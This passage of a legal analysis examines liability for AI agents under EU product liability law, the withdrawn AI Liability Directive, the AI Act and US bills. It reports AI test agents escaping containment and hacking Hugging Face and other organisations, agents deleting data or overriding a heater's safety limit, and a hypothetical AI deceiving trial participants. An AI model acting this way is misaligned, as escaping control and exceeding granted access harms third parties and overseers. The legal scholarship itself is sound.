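In November 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission reported on liability for AI and other new technologies. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that could seriously harm the public, such as vehicles and drones. It defined an operator as whoever controls the risk and benefits from the technology. A system could have both a front-end operator, which decides when to use it, and a back-end operator, which keeps shaping its features and supplies essential support. Whichever had more control over the risk would be strictly liable. With a hosted AI agent, the deployer is the front-end operator, and the builder or model developer is the back-end operator.

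In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law along these lines. Its draft would have made both kinds of operator strictly liable for high-risk AI. A victim could have collected the whole sum from either, and the one that paid could have recovered from the other according to how much control each had. The draft capped liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain financial losses, and it made insurance compulsory. Operators of other AI systems could have avoided liability by proving they had taken care. Unlike German keeper liability for cars, this scheme could have held liable the firm able to change the agent's behaviour. But it depended on a list of high-risk systems, and general-purpose agents are hard to place on such a list.

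In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed a revised product liability directive and, alongside it, an AI Liability Directive that kept fault as the basis of liability but made causation easier to prove. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online history, describes the proposal's two main tools as a rebuttable presumption of causality and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Z, the cloud provider in the Singapore hypothetical, would still have had to prove that Company Y carelessly skipped a safety test and that this probably influenced what the agent did. A court could then have presumed that the missing test led to the break-in.

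### The argument over withdrawal

A study for the Parliament in September 2024 recommended going further by covering general-purpose AI and replacing the proposal with a regulation on all software, which would apply directly in every member state. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Its reason was that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October. On 3 December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court.

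Calling the AI directive "premature" was partly justified in 2025, because neither the new product directive nor most of the AI Act, the EU's main law regulating AI, applied yet. But experience with the product directive could not have shown whether businesses needed more help, because businesses cannot claim compensation under it.

The dispute resumed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports on a debate in the Parliament that October. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, its manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.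 The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had likewise said that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

Neither side's argument quite fits the law. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it gives victims no right to compensation. The charger comparison doesn't account for the new product directive, which already treats harm from AI much like a burn from a charger. Van Sparrentak had a stronger case for liability that covers testing and development, because a manufacturer escapes liability under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer may be able to prove both when an agent breaks out of a test.

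### Which firms the directive reaches

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually cited as Directive 2024/2853, defines software as a product whether customers install it or use it online. Its recitals, the explanatory notes that guide courts in interpreting the articles, add that providers of AI systems are manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover an e-book with dangerous advice. This exclusion may protect providers from liability for some chatbot answers, but probably not for an agent that sends commands to other programs.

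| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Agent builder | The agent is defective, even if the fault lies in the model |
| Model developer | The model is defective and made the agent defective |
| Firm that sells another's agent under its own brand | As if it had built the agent |
| Firm that substantially modifies an agent, then supplies it or puts it into service | As manufacturer of the modified agent |
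| Importer or EU representative of a foreign manufacturer | Alongside that manufacturer |
| Distributor | It cannot name a liable firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Deployer that only uses the agent | Never |

A bank that builds an agent for its own staff also counts as a manufacturer. A tool is part of the agent only if the builder supplied it or agreed to its connection. Making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement, so Anysphere would not be responsible for a defect in Railway's software just because Cursor could send it commands.

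The rules on importers suit shipped goods better than subscriptions, because a consumer who signs up on an American company's website may have no importer to sue. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, unless they release the model as open source. The product directive's definition of an authorised representative seems broad enough to make that representative liable, though courts have yet to consider it.

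Fine-tuning a model may count as a substantial modification. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the danger. Teaching a model a company's vocabulary would rarely qualify, but training it to stop asking for confirmation might. The original manufacturer stays liable for changes it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own computers arguably consents to its customers' changes, in which case it could not defend itself by showing that the fault arose later. In the United States, by contrast, fine-tuning usually strengthens the developer's defence.

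### What makes an agent defective

Under the new product directive, an agent is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to propose a better design, as they would under the American Restatement. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, the product's ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

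Under one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This weakens the argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. But a recital cannot replace the article's requirement that the product be defective. An agent that makes one harmful mistake in a million tasks may be as safe as the public can expect, and so not defective. The directive does not set an acceptable error rate.

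Warnings count for less than they might in negligence, because a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that could go wrong. Company Y's warning that its agent may act unexpectedly would not make a dangerous design safe.

Manufacturers of most goods are liable only for defects present when the product went on sale. A software maker remains in control of its product for as long as it can supply updates, so it is also liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to provide updates needed to keep the product safe. A safer new version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, which removes one reason for withholding a fix. A user who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less compensation.

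### Disclosure and presumptions

Victims must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because manufacturers hold most of the evidence, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It may also require the defendant to compile scattered records into a document the claimant can understand.

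These rules apply only between the parties to the lawsuit. A victim who sues the agent builder alone may not be able to get the model developer's test results, which is a reason to sue both.

A court must presume that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
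- The agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of damage, the court must presume causation as well.

Another presumption seems designed for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes proof difficult. This is a large concession in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, so a developer with good test records can still win.

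### Undiscoverable defects and free software

A manufacturer can also escape liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the manufacturer knew.

This changes the earlier example of the developer that could save $2,500 by not looking for a hidden failure. If $1,000 of research using known methods would have revealed the failure, the developer cannot use the defence, and the court does not have to decide whether skipping the research was careless. The defence would matter more for a failure that no existing test could detect. Even then, a victim could argue that the defect was the agent's excessive freedom to act, which was obvious.

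States may keep existing laws that deny this defence. They may also deny it for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it, so a state could deny it for AI agents. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

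The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If Anysphere built an agent on a hobbyist's open-source model, Anysphere, not the hobbyist, would be liable for the model's defects. A company that publishes a model's weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for the exemption, because giving something away can still be a commercial activity. Its licence may also restrict use too much for the model to count as free and open-source software.

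### A consumer with burns

Suppose Alice lets Company Y's assistant control an electric heater through the heater maker's app, and asks it to warm her flat before a guest arrives. The heater keeps switching off at its temperature limit, so the assistant raises the limit. A fire breaks out and burns her guest, Ben. He loses €60,000 in medical costs and wages. He also loses a laptop he used for both work and games, his private photographs and a report he was writing for a client.

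Ben can sue Y although he never bought anything from it, because the directive protects any natural person. Overriding a safety limit during an ordinary household task looks like an obvious malfunction. If the court disagrees, Ben can ask for disclosure and then rely on the presumption for complex cases. Y cannot use its contract with Alice to limit what it owes him. It also cannot reduce his compensation by showing that Alice had left the heater too close to a curtain, because a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. If Alice had been burned instead, her own carelessness could have reduced her compensation.

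Ben can also sue the model developer if the model itself was defective, and he can collect the full amount from either firm. The developer has a defence if Y's design caused the fault, for example if Y told the model to complete every task without asking. The heater's maker might be liable too, for letting connected software switch off a safety feature.

The directive allows no cap on Ben's compensation. His laptop qualifies because he used it partly for private purposes. The old rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new ones do not (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

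### A business with a deleted database

If the PocketOS deletion had happened in Europe under the new directive, PocketOS could not have claimed, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. A sole trader could not claim for a deleted customer database either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. According to the recitals, this exclusion applies even if the owner also used the data privately, which makes the rule for data stricter than the rule for laptops.

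The rental firms' lost business was pure economic loss, which does not create a claim either. The drivers were natural persons, but they suffered no injury, and the lost records belonged to businesses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ben's medical costs and lost wages | Yes |
| Ben's pain | If national law compensates pain |
| Laptop used for work and games | Yes |
| Private photographs without a backup | Yes, the cost of restoring them |
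| Report for a client | No |
| PocketOS's database | No |
| Rental firms' lost business | No |
| Drivers' wasted Saturday | No |
| Money an agent spends without permission | No |

The directive would not help anyone in Alice's original case either. It would not cover Z, because Z is a company, or the people whose documents leaked, because they suffered a breach of privacy, which the directive treats separately from the destruction of data. Those people may have claims under data protection law.

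The European Parliament and Council left out professional data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. This exclusion is defensible for a firm like PocketOS, which chose its suppliers and could have bought insurance. It is harder to defend for the rental firms, which had no contract with Anysphere or Railway.

Businesses must therefore rely on national law. PocketOS would start with its contracts, where the directive's ban on limiting liability does not protect it. Contracts may leave even private customers to bear financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and notes that the directive does not cover financial losses.

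Without a contract, the result depends heavily on the country. German tort law protects listed interests such as health and property, but it generally does not cover purely financial loss. Some German courts have treated deleting files as damage to the disk that held them, but that would not help a cloud customer, who doesn't own the disk. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, which can include financial loss. Anysphere might therefore be liable to a rental firm in Lyon for a careless deletion but not to one in Munich.

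### How the AI Act affects these claims

The AI Act regulates two of the same roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its work. For high-risk systems, providers must manage risks, check their training data, record the system's operation and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs.

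If a provider breaks one of these duties, a victim may be able to rely on the presumption of defect. According to the recitals, these breaches include failing to equip a product with legally required logging. A deployer's breach is more useful as evidence of fault under national law. In Germany, breaking a statute intended to protect others can make a firm liable even for pure economic loss, so the AI Act might allow claims for such loss that general tort law excludes. It is unsettled which of the Act's duties count as protective in this sense.

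Most of these arguments cannot be used yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts begin in August 2028. Suppose an agent that sorts emergency calls sends an ambulance to the wrong address next year and a patient is harmed. The patient could still sue under the product directive, but could not obtain a presumption of defect by showing that the agent lacked the logs required by the AI Act.

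Two sets of duties already apply. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but this duty will seldom help a victim prove a physical defect. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, which the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A victim could argue that this duty is a safety requirement, but a court may not accept that it was meant to prevent a single household fire, because it concerns dangers on a very large scale.

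A coding agent such as Cursor would not normally be high-risk, so for a company like PocketOS the postponement changes little.

### Which states are ready

Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law by August 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would apply only from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Reed Smith had seen no public progress by August in several other states, including Spain and Greece.

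If a member state is late in transposing the directive, someone like Ben would have to rely on its old product liability law, because victims generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret the old law in line with the new directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that fails, the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

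Agents already on sale also stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new one. An AI system's continued learning can have the same effect. An agent launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules when its builder switches it to a much more capable model.

National versions of the directive already differ, although it is meant to produce uniform rules. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts of the presumption for complex cases, which may make it easier for claimants to use. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark would make distributors prove that they were not careless. A company that sells the same agent across Europe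 could face different rules of proof over the same fault.

### What the rules ask of each firm

The directive puts the most pressure on the agent builder, which is liable for every part of the agent. The builder has reason to limit dangerous actions, choose its model carefully and keep records that could rebut a presumption. A model developer has reason to look for hidden faults and keep fixing a model that it still controls. It also has reason to tell builders plainly what the model cannot safely do, because it may have a defence if a builder ignores that advice.

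Suppose all the harm in the earlier $1,000,000 example were personal injury, and courts found both the model and the agent defective each time. If national law divided the loss equally between developer and builder, the developer's $1,500 precaution would save it $2,000 and the builder's $900 precaution would save it $1,500, so both would take care. The deployer would skip its $500 precaution because it would face no liability under the directive. The total cost would then be $5,400. National negligence law could reduce that to $3,900 by making the deployer liable too. But if all the harm were to business data or finances, the directive would give none of the three firms a reason to spend money on safety.

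The withdrawn AI directive would have covered some of that second kind of harm, because businesses could have used it in fault claims. Without it, they depend on each member state's rules of evidence. Belgium's government, for example, has acknowledged that the product directive requires more disclosure than Belgian courts could previously order. An injured consumer there will be able to get a developer's test records more easily than a company that lost money because of the same agent.

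Most of the differences between states would have remained even if the AI directive had not been withdrawn. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and it let each state decide what counts as fault and which losses a victim can recover. It might have helped a rental firm in Munich prove why an agent deleted its bookings, but the firm would probably still have had no claim in tort for the business it lost.

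## Proposals to make developers strictly liable, and proposals to shield them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was the model developer, agent builder and deployer, and no outside user had given the agents a task, so liability did not have to be divided among firms. Still, it was unclear whether American law would make OpenAI pay, and members of Congress began drafting bills to settle the question.

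### The Hugging Face incident

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI had reduced some of their safeguards. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that the agents got out of the closed test environment on 9 July and into Hugging Face's live systems two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and counted about 17,000 actions by the intruder.

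The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the break-in had affected its data. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to suspect its own agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

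Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations, two of which had not noticed. A configuration mistake had left some test environments connected to the internet.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first responded with requests rather than a lawsuit. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the breach.

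California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers or disturbs the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also alleges unfair business practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then obstructed the state's inquiry. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

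Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face. Giving up profits may also be a weak deterrent, because an internal test earns nothing directly and the harm it causes may far exceed any profit.

### Why the hacking law fits badly

If a person had deliberately broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, which also lets victims sue for their losses. The statute generally applies only to defendants who acted knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI meant its agents to hack within the test, but nobody at the company appears to have intended an attack on Hugging Face.

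Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes three situations. A user who tells an agent to break into a company is liable much as if they had used any other tool. If the instructions were vague, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable and whether the user deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. Prosecutors would have the most difficulty when an agent leaves its permitted area and neither its developer nor its operator expected it to. Earlier incidents or disabled safeguards would make intent easier to argue, which is one reason the 80 alleged losses of control matter.

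Cohen and colleagues argue that a clause about reckless damage offers a way around the problem, because a company may be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model a route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result.

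In *United States v. Morris* (1991), one of their precedents, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet. The case is hard to apply to OpenAI because Morris, though he had not meant to cause damage, had written his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents contained.

The CFAA works better when a company knows which systems its agent enters. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI browser kept shopping in customers' Amazon accounts, with the customers' consent, after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. An appeals court has paused the injunction while it considers the case.

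The statute also expressly rules out civil claims for negligent design of software. Hugging Face could still sue in negligence under state law, but much of its loss was probably financial, so it might face the gap that Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees a similar gap when an agent does something the law would punish a person for doing. Weil warned that victims might then find nobody to hold responsible, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

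### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed making developers strictly liable by treating the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

The main argument for strict liability is that negligence cases focus on the wrong decision. A claimant has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. But nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, so the most important decision may be whether to train or release it at all. Courts rarely examine that decision in a negligence case, just as they don't ask whether a careful driver's trip was worthwhile. Under strict liability, the developer itself has to weigh the expected harm when deciding whether to go ahead.

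American courts could adopt this rule without new legislation, but Ryan Calo told Axios that they are unlikely to if they see AI as socially useful. Courts would also have to decide whether an activity with more than a billion users is too common for the rule to apply.

Strict liability alone cannot deal with harms too large for the developer to pay for, which Weil calls uninsurable risks. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer took such a risk. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries are serious, but the developer can afford to compensate them. A system with the same tendencies could have done far more damage in another setting.

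A simplified version of the reasoning runs as follows. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, *H* the harm, and *A* the most the developer can pay. Ordinary damages leave an expected harm of *p*(*H* − *A*) that the developer never has to consider. If *q* is the chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, the punitive damages *D* in that case should be:

*D* = *p*(*H* − *A*) / *q*

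Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer can pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer expects to pay only $1 million. Suppose the model also has a 1% chance of causing a related accident with $5 million of harm. Punitive damages of $900 million for the smaller accident would add the missing $9 million to the developer's expected costs.

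Halving both risks would cost the developer $3 million and avoid about $5 million of expected harm. Under ordinary strict liability, this precaution saves the developer only $525,000, so the developer does not take it. With the punitive damages, it saves the developer just over $5 million, so the developer takes it.

The formula depends heavily on *p*, the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If the court's experts put it at one in a million, the award falls to $90 million. Experts disagree about such risks by much more than a factor of ten.

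Punitive damages could also encourage developers to take the wrong precaution. For example, a $200,000 filter that prevented the smaller accident but did nothing about the catastrophe would save the developer more than $9 million in expected damages, and the warning from the smaller accident would be lost. To address this, Weil would attach larger punitive damages to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That is sensible, but the court would have another quantity to estimate.

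Constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The award in the example is 180 times the victims' loss. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, as Tesla argued in *Benavides*. Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness. A statute could remove that requirement but not the constitutional limit.

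The Hugging Face incident resembles the cases Weil has in mind, because the damage seems to have been small compared with what similar agents might do to a hospital or a power grid. If a court awarded only Hugging Face's repair costs, OpenAI would pay for only a small part of the risk it took.

### Three bills

The bills in Congress are less ambitious than Weil's proposal. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

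Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and covers only hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

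Reports differ on whether the senators formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to do so. Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, used the word "announced".

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would instead protect developers from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date a model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, and a specification of how the model is meant to behave. As NBC News reported, the bill gives no immunity for recklessness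 or wilful misconduct and does not cover self-driving cars.

| | CLAIM Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developers | Operators and developers of agents | The professional, under existing law; the developer only if it loses its protection |
| To whom | Third parties harmed by AI | Victims of hacking; attorneys general can also act | Clients and others who could sue under existing law |
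| What must be proved | Harm by the developer's AI, but not carelessness | Operator: knowledge. Developer: actual or expected knowledge of the hacking ability, and missing safeguards | An existing claim, and a reason the protection doesn't apply |
| Main defence | Reasonable care is no defence | Operator: it did not know. Developer: reasonable safeguards | The required documents, without recklessness or wilful misconduct |
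| Status | Draft, October 2026 | Announced October 2026 | Introduced June 2025, not law |

The Hugging Face incident would be a fairly simple case under the CLAIM Act, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents did it. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the argument would be about whether the closed environment was a reasonable safeguard, since OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack and plainly knew they could. This test is much like negligence, and it would remove the need to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. It could also expose a developer to criminal punishment for something that it merely should have known, which is harsh by the usual standards of criminal law. Before the announcement, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) had described Hawley's plan as covering "reckless design", which would be harder to prove.

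The RISE Act would not affect the Hugging Face case, because no professional was serving a client. The Act makes most sense for software that gives advice, since a radiologist who knows a tool's weaknesses can check its answer. A lawyer has much less chance to check the work of an agent that files court papers overnight.

A bigger problem is that the bill rewards disclosure rather than care. A developer could publish an accurate account of a dangerous fault, decline to make an inexpensive fix, and keep its protection unless a court found that reckless. In the earlier example of a possible $1,000,000 loss, suppose both the model developer and the agent builder had immunity and the deployer remained liable. If the firms did not bargain, the total cost would be $8,500 instead of $3,900. Hospitals and large law firms could recover some of the difference by demanding safer products, but a doctor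 in a small practice could not.

### Lawsuits instead of rules, and the states

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new regulation. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has argued that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

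This position assumes that existing law would hold developers liable, which is doubtful for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could help hold them liable. But Ohm also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury. For other losses, Ohm proposed letting people sue under the CFAA over an agent's attack. The CFAA already allows civil claims, so this change would matter mainly if it also relaxed the intent requirement.

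Most of the liability that Bessent praised comes from state law, but several proposals in Congress would override state laws on AI. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

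The sponsors argue for a single national law because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," they wrote in an article that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes. This is a good argument for uniform audits and reports, which would otherwise vary from state to state for the same model, but a weaker one for tort law, because manufacturers of cars and medicines already sell nationally under fifty sets of state tort rules.

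The effect on victims would depend on how Congress worded the override. If it covered only statutes written for AI, Hugging Face could still sue for negligence and California could sue OpenAI for public nuisance. But federal law can displace ordinary tort claims even when Congress doesn't say so plainly. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a state claim over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), federal approval of a drug's label did not prevent a patient from suing over an inadequate warning. A clause that expressly preserved tort claims would avoid most of this uncertainty.

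Congress could instead replace state claims with federal ones. A Senate draft would let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty while overriding state rules on AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Another draft from September 2026 would combine a duty of care with federal power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An override without either replacement would remove some of the lawsuits the administration says it relies on.

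### Open-ended liability

Lummis's office complained that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their products. The worry is stronger under strict liability, because a general-purpose model can contribute to almost any kind of loss. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that Hawley's earlier bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. Several Republican senators at the September hearing stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

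A cap on damages is the most direct reply, and it can preserve the developer's incentive to take care. In the $1,000,000 example, the developer's $1,500 precaution cuts the chance of loss by 0.4 percentage points, so it remains worthwhile as long as the cap is above $375,000. With a cap of $500,000, the developer would still take the precaution but would face half the maximum bill, and victims would bear the rest.

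Caps are much less suitable for catastrophes. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer's limited assets already cap what it can pay, and a legal cap of $10 billion would cut its expected payment from $1 million to $100,000.

Other proposals limit strict liability to the gravest harms. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, would impose strict liability starting at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, counted per event or over any 12 months. The Institute for Law & AI would apply strict liability to attacks on critical infrastructure and to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is especially concerned about criminal misuse of the model,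 because courts may decide that the criminal's act breaks the link between the developer and the harm.

Defining the rule by the harm avoids having to list high-risk uses, which is difficult for a general-purpose agent. But the Institute's one-page summary describes these harms as "on a magnitude no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", so strict liability begins at about the point where the developer is least likely to be able to pay. The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in unless the break-in significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Weil's approach has the advantage of applying to smaller accidents, while the developer is still solvent.

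### Careless users and careful developers

If developers pay for everything, deployers and users may take less care. The law can avoid much of this problem by letting a developer that has compensated a third party recover the money from a careless deployer, as in the earlier example.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make such recovery difficult. It exempts deployers and end users, divides the loss among frontier developers, and voids contracts that make others indemnify them. Existing negligence law would still apply to a careless deployer, but a victim whom the developer had paid in full would have no reason to sue the deployer. The exemption protects small businesses from paying for a catastrophe they could not have prevented. It would be harder to justify for a power company that gave an agent unrestricted control of its grid. The Hawley–Murphy bill keeps operators liable, although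 an operator that never asked what its agent could do might claim that it did not know.

Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that firms hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Strict liability rewards care, despite another complaint that it treats careful and careless developers alike. Both pay after an accident, but the careful developer has fewer accidents. In the example, a careless developer expects to pay $10,000 a year. A careful one expects to pay $6,000, plus $1,500 for its precaution, leaving it $2,500 better off. A fairer complaint is that $5,000 of that $6,000 comes from risks that the builder and the deployer could have removed. Letting the developer recover from those firms would address this better than giving it immunity.

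Strict liability could also make developers less willing to look for incidents and admit to them. Anthropic found its three break-ins by checking old test records, and at least two of the victims might never have known. Under strict liability, each discovery could bring a claim that is almost impossible to defend against. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment larger than the likely damages, would help. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair the harm, but its warning is weaker than a statute would be.

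Some of the pressure on developers comes from outside the courts. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. Concern for reputation may therefore give developers some of the same incentive to prevent harm that liability would, but only for incidents that become public.

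### Small firms and open-weight models

Strict liability would burden small developers most, because one large judgment could bankrupt them. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this by covering only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale of training few companies can afford. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it will exclude any model trained with less that becomes just as dangerous.

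Exempting small firms also has drawbacks. Firms that could not pay for a large loss already have too little reason to prevent it, and large developers might leave risky products to exempt firms.

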